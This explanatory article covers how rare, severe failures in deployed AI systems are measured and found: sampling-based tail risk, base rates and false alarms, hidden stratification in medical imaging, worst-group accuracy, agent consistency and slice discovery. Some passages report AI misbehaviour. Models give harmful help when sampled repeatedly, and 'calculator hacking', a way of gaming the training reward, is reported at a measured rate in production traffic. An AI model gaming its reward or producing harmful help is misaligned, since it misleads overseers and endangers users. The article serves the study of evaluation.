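# Detecting Outliers and Tail Risks in Deployed AI Systems

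## What is a tail failure in an AI system?

A tail failure is an AI system failure that is rare, unusually severe, or both, and so barely moves the system's average score. The term comes from statistics, where the tail of a distribution is the far end, where values seldom occur. A chatbot that answers millions of questions well but occasionally gives dangerous medical advice has a tail failure. So does a scan-reading program that works in nearly every hospital but misreads images from one make of machine.

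Developers mostly train and test AI systems for average performance. Training adjusts a neural network to reduce its mean error over many examples, and a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, usually yields a single percentage of right answers. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that such training can fail to control the probability of rare, harmful events. A developer with a few hundred users might never see one, but they are more likely to occur at ChatGPT's scale. Its users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

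### Four problems under one name

People who write about outliers and tail risk in AI mean at least four different things, and a method that finds one of them can be useless for another.

A tail failure can involve an unusual input. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it comes from a different source or population than the training data, such as a picture of a frog given to a program that learned only cats and dogs. The boundary is often vague. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles in steps. A classifier's accuracy fell from about 94% on the originals to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, with no clear step at which the photographs stopped being ordinary.

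An AI system can also produce a rare bad output on an ordinary input. A language model normally picks each next word at random, according to computed probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly worded requests for harmful help, such as writing an email that tricks people out of their banking details. The requests contained no jailbreaks (special wordings that get around a model's safety training). When the researchers took one answer per request, always following the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help on 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to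 17.9%. Although the requests sought harmful help, their wording stayed fixed, so only chance determined whether a random answer was a refusal or harmful. The query-level risk of an input is the probability that the model, when sampled, produces a given bad output on that input. Some papers call it elicitation probability.

A system can also do badly nearly every time on a small group of cases. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compares 34 models on a set of clinical questions and finds the dangerous errors concentrated in a few questions. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, and 33 chose an answer that the study classes as high-risk. On several questions, the high-risk error rate averaged above 60% across six ways of running the models, some of which supplied relevant evidence. Checking one model against another gives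 a doctor no protection here, because the models tend to agree on the wrong answer. A slice is a group of cases that share a feature and on which performance can be measured separately. How much a bad slice lowers the overall score depends on its share of all cases.

Last, a single loss can be far larger than all the others. The Alignment Research Center imagines an AI assistant that suggests actions for engineering projects. Most of its mistakes would presumably require some rework. A suggestion that led people to build a doomsday device would be far worse, but each mistake would add one to an error count, so severity has to be measured separately. The Center defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, and points out that even billions of samples might not contain an example.

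The four overlap in practice. The worst clinical question belongs to a failing group, and a patient could also pay heavily for the answer.

### Outliers and failures

An outlier is an input or behaviour far from what is usual for the system, whether or not anything goes wrong. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the self-driving taxi company's own account, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, treating them as four-way stops. Seven thousand dark signals in a day is about as unusual as city driving gets, and the cars handled those crossings correctly. (The day went less well in other respects, described below.)

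Inputs that cause failures can look normal. One of the image classifiers that Guérin and colleagues studied misclassifies 127 of the 50,000 pictures it was trained on. They also simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs, which rejects every out-of-distribution picture and accepts all others. Even in the easiest setting, where the unusual pictures showed kinds of object that the classifier had never learned, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most experiments. It missed more when the unusual pictures were distorted or deliberately manipulated. Guérin and colleagues therefore prefer to judge a detector by the errors it catches. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns camera-based aircraft landing, also discusses the distinction between unusual inputs and errors.

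Language models can also fail on inputs that look ordinary. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) fills templates for simple maths problems with different names, places and numbers. On some templates, a model fails between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 tries. The failures are spread evenly across names and places but cluster at a few numbers that look no more unusual than the rest.

### Graders

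To identify failures, developers use a grader, which is a model or rule that decides whether an output shows a given behaviour, or they have people judge the outputs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the trade-offs. Code that checks for an exact result is fast and cheap, but it rejects valid answers that its programmer did not foresee. A language model can grade free-form text, but its verdicts vary from run to run and developers have to calibrate it against human judgement. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive.

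Graders can mistake an outlier for a failure. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the test marked the attempt as failed.

A failure rate also depends on how failure is defined, so it means little unless the reader knows how the answers were graded. Angell and colleagues used a grader that scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A stricter or looser cut-off could have given different percentages. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that the gaps between models change when the definition of failure widens to include gibberish or a missing refusal.

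### The arithmetic of scale

If a system handles n requests and each fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is n × p. If the requests fail independently, the chance that all succeed is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of failure (p) and the system handles one million requests (n), the expected number of failures is one, and the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The two figures differ because some runs of a million requests contain more than one failure and about 37% contain none. At three million requests, the chance of at least one failure rises to 95%. Angell and colleagues use the same one-million-request example in a footnote but approximate the chance of any failure as n × p, which would make it 100%. That approximation works only when n × p is well below one.

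The multiplication matters at much higher failure rates when a user needs several successes in a row. Anthropic calculates that an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) with a 75% success rate will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) used graders to label 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT's production traffic, meaning real users' requests and the responses to them. The rates ranged from roughly 1 to 100 per 100,000 turns of conversation. At 2.5 billion messages a day, even one per 100,000 would be 25,000 cases daily. That figure is illustrative, since the study covered only OpenAI's reasoning models and excluded some users, including business customers. Small differences in p matter too. *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* notes that models with comparable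 benchmark scores can differ by a factor of ten or more in expected failures at scale.

The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that requests fail independently. Without that assumption, the expected number of failures stays the same, but the chance of seeing any can change. Suppose the million requests come in 1,000 batches of 1,000, and each batch either fails as a whole, with probability one in a million, or succeeds as a whole. The expected number of failed requests is still one, but the chance of seeing any drops from 63% to about 0.1% because failures now come 1,000 at a time.

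The San Francisco blackout was partly a failure of this kind. Waymo's cars occasionally request a confirmation check before they cross a dark traffic signal, and that had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars requested checks at once that a backlog formed, and Waymo concedes that the delays added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the taxis froze and caused traffic jams. A delay at one junction would have been a nuisance, but the blackout caused many on the same day.

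### Base rates and false alarms

Rarity also makes failures hard to detect in live traffic. The difficulty depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the failure occurs, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of normal cases that the detector flags.

Suppose ten of a million interactions are failures, and a detector catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of normal interactions. On average, it catches 9.5 of the ten failures. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 normal interactions, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real.

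In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

When b is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on f. Catching all ten failures would add only half a true alarm on average, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would make about one alarm in 106 real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 normal cases, which is roughly the base rate.

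Computer security has long faced this problem. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits a 2000 paper in which Stefan Axelsson argued that useful intrusion detection needs a very low false alarm rate. It finds that most machine-learning detectors still wrongly flagged around one normal event in 100. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers expected because of the same problem.

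AI companies face similar base rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. A bad reply to such a message would do harm, and these replies must be even rarer than the messages. With the detector from the worked case, about one in 106 alarms for psychosis or mania would be real. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

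A grader's false alarms can distort a measured failure rate. Williams and colleagues reported a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. If a grader wrongly flagged one normal turn in 1,000, false alarms alone would produce a rate of about 100 per 100,000.

An imperfect detector can still be useful. In the worked case, a reviewer who reads only the flagged interactions reads 1% of the traffic and sees 95% of the failures. The security developers took this approach because they preferred having human analysts sift through extra alarms to missing attacks. It becomes impractical at the largest scale. A 1% false alarm rate on 2.5 billion messages a day means 25 million false alarms a day, so the flagged cases need a second, more exact filter before a person looks at them.

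### What averages catch

Ordinary monitoring is good at catching problems that affect many requests at once. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) separate functionality monitoring, which checks that a system still works as intended, from operational monitoring, which checks that its infrastructure provides consistent service. An outage shows up immediately in response times and error counts. Broad regressions, where an update makes the system worse at things it used to do, show up in what Anthropic calls regression evals, which are tasks the system should pass nearly 100% of the time. Any drop in the score means something has broken. Teams run the same tasks continuously to catch drift, a gradual change in performance. Drift is harder to see when it comes from the users' side, and Rao and colleagues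 list detecting drift and the shortage of reliable correct answers to check against among the unsolved problems.

Random sampling can readily detect a broad change in a system's error rate. If the rate doubles from 2% to 4%, a random sample of 10,000 requests will contain about 400 errors instead of 200, and chance alone typically changes that count by only about 14. But if a dangerous failure becomes ten times as common, going from one in a million requests to ten in a million, about nine in ten samples of that size will not contain a single case.

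## Why does a good average hide bad failures?

An average counts each group of cases in proportion to its size, so a small group can do very badly without changing the average much. Suppose a system handles 98% of its cases at 99% accuracy and the other 2% at 50%. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 98.0%. If an update then raises the large group's accuracy to 99.5% and lowers the small group's to 30%, overall accuracy rises to 98.1%.

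| Group | Cases | Errors before | Errors after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 98,000 | 980 | 490 |
| Small | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,980 | 1,890 |

A developer who looks only at the bottom row sees 90 fewer errors and ships the update, even though people in the small group now get a wrong answer seven times in ten.

If a small group makes up a share w of all cases, a gain of d × w / (1 − w) points everywhere else cancels a fall of d points in that group. With w at 2%, a gain of 0.41 points hides a fall of 20. A group that makes up 0.1% of cases could fail every time and lower the overall average by only a tenth of a point. Training can also worsen results for a small group in exchange for gains elsewhere, without anyone intending it, because the exchange lowers the mean error.

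Whether real systems behave this way is an empirical matter, and much of the evidence comes from medical imaging.

### Hidden stratification

A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that differ in appearance and risk. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term hidden stratification for data that contain such unrecognised subsets. Testers can't score a subset separately if nobody has labelled it, so a model can fail on that subset and still have a good average score. Serious diseases also tend to be rarer than mild ones, so the average may hide failures on the most serious cases.

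The team looked for hidden subsets in three ways. In schema completion, an expert lists the relevant subsets in advance and labels the test cases accordingly, so this method misses any subset the expert did not think of. In error auditing, an expert looks for something the model's mistakes have in common, but can overlook a rare subset. The team also tried a simple clustering algorithm, with mixed results.

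The most worrying result came from an audit using CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. One of the conditions it covers is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewing a model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then scored the cases with and without drains separately, using the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and only 0.77 on cases without.

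About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a chest drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients who had already been diagnosed and treated. A hospital that bought the model because of that score would have a detector that works less well on untreated patients, for whom a pneumothorax can be fatal.

The other medical results are more mixed. A hip fracture model from the Royal Adelaide Hospital had an AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. The gap was statistically significant, but there were only 38 subtle fractures, of which the model missed about four. On MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays, a model trained to separate normal from abnormal images had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Degenerative disease was the most common of the three abnormalities that a radiologist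 relabelled, so the subset a model fails on isn't always rare. The original labels marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think this failure is unlikely to matter to patients.

Medical data make it hard to separate causes, so the team also ran experiments on CIFAR-100, which contains 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each divided into five narrower ones. They trained a model on the broad classes alone. In some broad classes, accuracy on the worst narrow class was more than 30 points below accuracy on the whole class. Shuffling the narrow labels at random cut the variance in accuracy between them by 66% on average, so most of the gap is not due to chance.

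In an experiment that deliberately damaged the training data, removing three quarters of the dolphin pictures cut accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell from 69% to 65%. Giving a quarter of the mountain pictures a wrong label cut accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%, while accuracy on the broad class that includes mountains fell only five points.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues conclude that the effect appears under four conditions, alone or in combination:

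- the subset is rare;
- its labels are unreliable;
- the features that distinguish it are subtle;
- the model relies on a spurious correlate, meaning a feature that tends to accompany the right answer without causing it, as the drain does.

The evidence is strongest for the first two conditions, because the CIFAR-100 experiments changed them directly. In the medical data, the conditions occur together. For example, pneumothorax cases without a drain were less common, and small untreated ones are also hard to see. Rarity alone does not guarantee failure, since metal implants were the rarest of the three MURA abnormalities and the model found them most easily.

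### A study that found no gap

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested Annalise CXR, a commercial program that looks for 124 findings on chest X-rays, on 2,557 studies. The program's AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, a form that pushes the organs in the middle of the chest to one side. The researchers also checked subgroups of patients without a drain, without fractures, without air under the skin, or not upright. Every subgroup met their standard for being no worse, which was that they could statistically rule out an AUC more than 0.05 below the overall figure.

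The result is plausible because the program's training labels included drains as a separate finding, which would make it less likely to confuse the treatment with the disease. AUC dropped most in patients who were not upright, the only one of the four subgroups that the training labels did not cover. Luke Oakden-Rayner, who led the earlier study, also co-authored this one.

One reason for caution is that Seah's contact address was at annalise.ai, the company that makes the product. The test also contained only 49 cases of tension pneumothorax, and its images came from the same population as the training images. Seah and colleagues concede that the study may have been too small to detect subtle differences. They also compared each subgroup with the full test set, which includes that subgroup, so any gap looks smaller. The study is therefore decent evidence that detailed labels help, but weaker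 evidence that the program would perform well at an unfamiliar hospital.

Even a thorough subgroup check can point to the wrong group, because groups overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* accounts for this overlap in mammography. After adjustment for breast density, race and age, architectural distortion, a disturbed pattern in the breast tissue, still raised the risk of a missed abnormality. Neither density nor race was significantly associated with misses, though density did affect false alarms.

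### When the ranking of models reverses

Across many models, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data tend to rise together, a pattern researchers call accuracy-on-the-line. This supports the common practice of choosing the model with the best average score and assuming it will also be best on new data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the pattern can hold for a new dataset as a whole but reverse within a large part of it.

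In an invented example, model A beats model B at its home hospital. For three quarters of the patients at a second hospital, A is right 80% of the time and B 82%. For the remaining quarter, A is right 90% of the time and B 60%. A is more accurate overall, by 82.5% to 76.5%, although B is more accurate for most patients.

To look for such reversals, the MIT team trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, measured each one's accuracy on held-out data from the familiar setting, and recorded which examples from the new setting it classified correctly. A method called OODSelect then searches for a subset of the new examples, of a chosen size, on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their accuracy in the familiar setting. Choosing examples one by one from tens of thousands would take too much computation, so the method gives every example a weight between 0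 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights, with a penalty for straying from the chosen size.

The researchers report the largest subset of the new data on which the correlation reached about −0.3, meaning that models with higher home accuracy tended to do worse on it. This subset made up 6% of the new data for recognising objects in sketches, 25% for wildlife photographs, 25% and 40% for tumour slides from two hospitals, 50% for toxic online comments and 75% for chest X-rays. Over all the new X-rays, the correlation was strongly positive, at 0.86.

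In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher, says that the best model on average could be "the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". These percentages are easy to mistake for failure rates, but they are the sizes of the subsets on which the ranking tends to reverse. A correlation of −0.3 is weak, so many models that are strong on average can still be strong on those subsets. As in the invented example, the model that is better on average may also lose by only a little.

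A search for reversals could find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples with one set of models and measured the correlation on others. The reversal was weaker but still present when the two sets of models came from different families of neural network. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the most often misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect was selecting for something other than difficulty.

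It is less clear which patients are affected. Chest X-ray models that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (affecting the lining around the lungs) and on those with an enlarged central chest area. But one label for pleural conditions applied to 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set, which is too small a difference for a hospital to use in deciding which patients to watch.

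The finding may not apply to today's general-purpose models. When the team tested vision-language models, which had no special training on these tasks, the correlations on the selected subsets were all positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers don't take this as evidence of robustness, because both settings may have been new to those models, or both may have been in their training data.

### Worst-group accuracy

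The obvious remedy is to score each group separately and report the lowest score, called worst-group accuracy. In the opening example, worst-group accuracy falls from 50% to 30%, which reveals the harm that the average hid. A less strict measure, the equally weighted mean of the group scores, falls from 74.5% to about 64.8%.

The field uses both average and subgroup measures. *Rank2Replace* (2026) reports average-group and worst-group accuracy for image classifiers. In Waterbirds, a standard test set, each group is a combination of bird type and background, such as water birds on land. In medicine, *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes evaluation on subsets as an important requirement for approval by the FDA, the US regulator.

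Measuring a small group separately gives a much noisier score than measuring all cases together. If a group has n test cases and true accuracy p, chance typically moves its measured accuracy by √(p(1 − p)/n). A test of 1,000 cases would contain about 20 from the small group in the opening example. If the developer ran a fresh test of that size before and after the update, chance would typically shift the measured change by about 15 points, so a real fall of 20 points could easily go unnoticed. With 10,000 cases in each test, chance would typically shift it by about 5 points, and the fall would stand out. For an overall accuracy of 98% on 1,000 cases, chance typically moves the score by less than half a point.

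Picking the minimum can also mislead, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually too low. If 20 groups of 50 cases each all have a true accuracy of 90%, the worst will typically score around 82% by chance, and a team could spend weeks trying to fix a problem that doesn't exist. A review of AI in cancer pathology, *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, therefore recommends that developers publish confidence intervals with their subgroup results.

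Larger groups reduce the noise. For one of its datasets, *Rank2Replace* treats whole environments as groups to avoid very small ones. But each larger group has its own average, which can hide a failing subset. A low score also doesn't show how to fix the failure. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that training a model on more examples from a weak subset can make it worse on others. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to define the groups first, unless an algorithm can search for them.

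### Scoring a single attempt

So far, each case has counted as either right or wrong. But a language model's answers vary from one try to the next, so testing a case only once cannot show whether the answer is dependable.

Imagine two models that both score 90%. The first always fails on the same tenth of the questions. The second has a 10% chance of failing on any question each time it is asked. If each model is asked every question four times, the first gets 90% of the questions right all four times, while the second is expected to do so for only 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Users can learn which questions to avoid with the first model, but they have to check every answer from the second.

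In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this difference. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those within a family differ slightly in names, order or layout. Every model answered every question six times.

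The usual score, pass@1, is the share of the six answers that are correct. A stricter score, pass^4, is the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct. If a model gets five of the six right, its pass@1 is 83% but its pass^4 is only 33%, because just 5 of the 15 sets of four exclude the wrong answer. The family score is the product of the pass^4 scores for the four questions in a family, and it estimates the chance of getting all 16 answers right.

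The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1. Their family scores averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Most of that drop comes from the changes in wording and layout, since they still scored 94% to 98% on four tries at an identical question.

Small differences in pass@1, the usual score, became large differences in the family score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 but 29.4 points behind on the family score. Refusals account for part of this, because Kelly and colleagues count them as failures. Without that rule, Opus 5.5 would score about four points higher.

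The models mostly failed on single questions within a family. If they simply lacked a skill, they should have failed the whole family together. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had just one faulty question, and the model answered the other three correctly all six times. Asking the same question repeatedly is therefore only a partial check. Averaged across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, and the rest from questions on which its answers varied.

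The average hides differences between groups here as well. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a family score of 63.1% at low reasoning effort and 80.5% at high effort, but the improvement was uneven across categories. The score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in maths and rule-following tasks, and from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision tasks. Scores for the smaller categories are also noisy. GPT-6.2 Astra's 88.9% in reasoning and language is based on 18 families, with a 95% confidence interval from 72.2% to 100%.

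The benchmark concentrates on known weak spots because the researchers kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier panel had got it wrong, so these figures are not everyday failure rates. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody measured how consistent they were across repeats and variants.

### Consistency in agents

An agent takes many steps, so it can vary in how it works as well as whether it succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate measures for these kinds of variation, each running from 0 to 1.

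**Outcome consistency** measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its runs, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the overall score is the mean over all tasks. With five runs per task, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1 because the measure is designed to be independent of how well the agent performs, so it is only meaningful alongside accuracy.

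**Trajectory consistency** compares an agent's actions in each pair of runs. One version compares how often each type of action occurs, using a statistical distance called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The other compares their order, by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other and dividing by the length of the longer sequence. Each score is 1 minus the average distance. Suppose an agent looks up a booking, checks the policy and issues a refund, but on the next run checks the policy before looking up the booking. The first version gives a score of 1 because the actions are the same, while the second gives 0.33 because two of the three positions have changed.

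**Resource consistency** measures how steady cost, time and similar quantities are across runs. For each quantity, the researchers divide the standard deviation by the mean. They then average the results and raise e to the negative of that average. If the standard deviation is half the mean for every quantity, the score is 0.61.

The Princeton team ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They used the 165 general-assistant tasks in the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Overall reliability, which also includes robustness to small changes and the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence, improved much less than task accuracy over the period, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely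 at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

Two benchmarks and 26 tasks are a small sample. Five runs per task are also unlikely to reveal rare failures. An agent that fails a task once in 1,000 attempts has a 99.5% chance of passing all five runs and earning a perfect consistency score.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities could hide a rare catastrophe. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of its violations, each rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1. This score is still an average, so an agent gets the same 0.99 whether it commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of tasks or a minor one in 4%. The review *Reliability Engineering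 for AI Systems* (2026) describes a mix of mostly benign failures and a few catastrophic ones as common among agents. Rabanser and colleagues also publish the violation rate and average severity separately, which makes it possible to distinguish the two agents.

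## How are failing groups of cases found without labels?

Slice discovery is the automatic search for groups of cases on which a model does badly. The developer supplies a trained model and test cases with correct answers, but no labels for the groups, such as "no chest drain" on an X-ray. A useful result is a group with a high error rate and a shared feature that a person can recognise.

### Searching recorded attributes

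The search is easiest when the test cases are rows in a table, with columns such as age, sex and occupation, because a program can then try combinations of columns. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a program of this kind called Slice Finder. It starts with single conditions, such as "education = doctorate", and compares the model's mean loss inside and outside each group. (Loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability.) It divides the difference by the typical spread of losses to get an effect size:

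φ = √2 × (mean loss inside − mean loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

If the effect size is large enough, Slice Finder checks whether the difference is statistically significant. It reports groups that pass both tests and adds another condition to those that don't. Testing groups before adding conditions favours large groups with short descriptions. In US census data, a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 had a mean loss of 0.35 overall, 0.44 for people with bachelor's degrees and 0.56 for the 400 or so with doctorates.

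A group defined by recorded columns is easy to understand, but the search can't find groups that depend on something the columns don't record, such as what is in the background of a photograph.

### Domino, step by step

Domino, an algorithm by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), works on images and other data without such columns. In one of their examples, a program that detects birds is trained on pictures in which birds mostly appear against the sky, and it wrongly reports birds in pictures of empty sky.

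Domino first turns each picture into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. For photographs it uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP gives similar pictures nearby vectors and places a phrase close to the pictures it describes.

Next, Domino sorts the pictures into 25 clusters. Each cluster has a typical vector, a mix of correct labels and a mix of model predictions. The weight of a picture's membership in a cluster is proportional to

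P(cluster) × P(vector | cluster) × P(label | cluster)^γ × P(prediction | cluster)^γ.

The algorithm alternates between calculating these weights and re-estimating each cluster from its members, until the clusters fit the data well. Clustering on the vectors alone could mix empty skies that the model gets right with those it gets wrong. Adding the labels and predictions separates them, and γ, which Eyuboglu and colleagues set to 10, controls how strongly these additions affect the clusters. If γ is too low, the clusters look coherent but may not contain many errors, and if it is too high, they contain errors that may have nothing else in common.

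Domino then ranks the clusters by how far the predictions differ from the labels. Suppose 90% of the pictures in a cluster have the label "no bird", but the model predicts "no bird" for only 30%. The shares differ by 0.6 for "no bird" and 0.6 for "bird", so the cluster scores 1.2 out of a possible 2.

Finally, Domino describes each cluster in words. It subtracts the average vector of the cluster's most common class, here "no bird", from the cluster's average vector. The difference represents what sets these pictures apart from other pictures without birds. Domino compares this difference with the vectors of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest match, ideally something like "a photo of sky".

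### Planted groups

Nobody has a complete list of the groups on which a real model fails, so researchers test these algorithms by creating failing groups on purpose. Eyuboglu and colleagues made a subclass rare, made the correct answer correlate with an irrelevant feature, or corrupted some of a subclass's labels. They trained a model on each altered dataset and kept only the datasets where the model did clearly worse on the intended group. This gave them 1,235 tests on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity.

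Domino recovered the planted group in 36% of the tests, while earlier methods recovered it in at most 23%. On photographs, Domino's top-ranked phrase was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of tests, depending on how the researchers had planted the group. All the methods tended to do worse on rare groups. Where the model relied on an irrelevant feature, sorting photographs by correct label and prediction worked better than Domino's clustering. The 36% may slightly understate Domino's performance, since a trained model can also fail on groups that nobody planted, and the tests didn't count finding those as a success.

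Scores also vary a lot between laboratories. The usual measure, precision-at-10, is the fraction of the ten most typical members of the best-matching cluster that belong to the planted group. On Waterbirds, *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.00 for Domino, while *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.53 for Domino with an ordinary neural network. Konforti and colleagues drew their search data from the training set, where water birds on land and land birds on water are rare, which may explain much of the difference.

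Ten typical members can also make a cluster seem to match a planted group better than it does. In the test where Domino scored 0.53, only about 5% of all cases in the matched clusters belonged to the planted groups. A developer who collected more training data to match the whole cluster would mostly collect images from outside the failing group.

The planted group can be too broad. In tests by Konforti and colleagues, about 80% of land birds on water, supposedly a failing group, were classified correctly. Their method, CB-SLICE, works on models that first predict recognisable features, such as a bird's size, and then use them to choose the class. It scored 0.78 and 0.83 on two such models, against 0.72 and 0.62 for Domino. One cluster of errors involved land birds that the model had wrongly judged to be medium-sized, which in this dataset is mostly a feature of water birds.

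### A trial on medical images

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (MICCAI 2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tested whether slice discovery could help hospitals monitor a model's performance. They tested one model that detects enlarged hearts on 22,281 chest X-rays, and another that distinguishes malignant from benign skin lesions on 68,496 images. They used a version of Domino that forms clusters without the correct diagnoses, since hospitals often lack these for new patients. Measuring accuracy within each cluster still requires the diagnoses. For comparison, they grouped patients by recorded attributes such as age, sex and other illnesses.

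The first test added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to the X-rays. Both marks tended to accompany disease in the training data. The conventional analysis used labels only for the lines and missed the much larger accuracy gaps associated with the tag. Domino used no labels for either mark, but found groups whose accuracy matched those gaps.

On the unaltered X-rays, Domino found groups on which the model was less than 60% accurate, although it was around 90% accurate on most groups. No group defined by the recorded attributes had accuracy that low. The discovered groups did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity, so a standard fairness check would probably have missed them. Among the skin lesions, Domino found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant cases on which the model was 5% accurate.

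That last result is less surprising given how the group was formed. With so few malignant cases in the group, 5% accuracy means that the model called about 95% or more of the benign lesions malignant. The clustering used the model's predictions, so it could form such a group largely by collecting lesions that the model had called malignant. Grouping patients by age or sex doesn't use those predictions. These patients did get wrong answers, but the gap doesn't prove that their lesions share a cause of failure. The discovered groups did align well with visible traits, namely lesion colour and size.

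The conference's reviewers raised other objections. One noted that the study had no statistical tests, another asked how many patients were in each group, and a third pointed out that the study offered no way to fix the failures it found. Bissoto and colleagues promised to add the group sizes and say more about practical use, but left further statistical tests to later work. The study is good evidence that recorded attributes can miss large gaps, but weaker evidence that a hospital would know what to do about them.

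### Groups that fail by chance

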